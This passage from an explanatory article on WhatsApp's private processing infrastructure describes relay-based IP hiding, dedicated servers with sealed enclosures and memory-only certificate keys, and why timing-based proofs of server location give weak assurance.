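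Similarly, in WhatsApp's service, Fastly sees a user's IP address but not the messages, and Meta's gateway receives the encrypted request without the address. Some features later connect the phone directly to a server, which can reveal the address to Meta, but only after the service has chosen that server.

### Dedicated servers and proof of location

Renting a whole server prevents attacks by other customers on the same processor, but not attacks by the host. More importantly, it lets the customer learn which chips to expect and reject attestation reports from any others.

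Hess and colleagues recommend combining this with physical controls. Security staff would inspect each server, watch its installation and put numbered seals on a locked enclosure. An internal authority would then issue the server a certificate identifying its chip. The server would keep the certificate's private key only in memory, and opening the enclosure would trigger a switch that cuts the power and so erases the key. The phone would refuse any server without a valid certificate. Meta hasn't said it has built all of this, though in 2025 it planned to add verifiable host certificates.

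Such a certificate would be more useful than proof of a server's geographic position. A customer could estimate position by sending a random number and timing the signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond must come from less than 150 kilometers away. But if the chip's signing time is uncertain by five milliseconds, the limit grows by 750 kilometers. Even a perfect measurement would identify only a region, and an attacker with a stolen VCEK could answer from a computer nearby. The test also wouldn't detect an interposer inside the right building.
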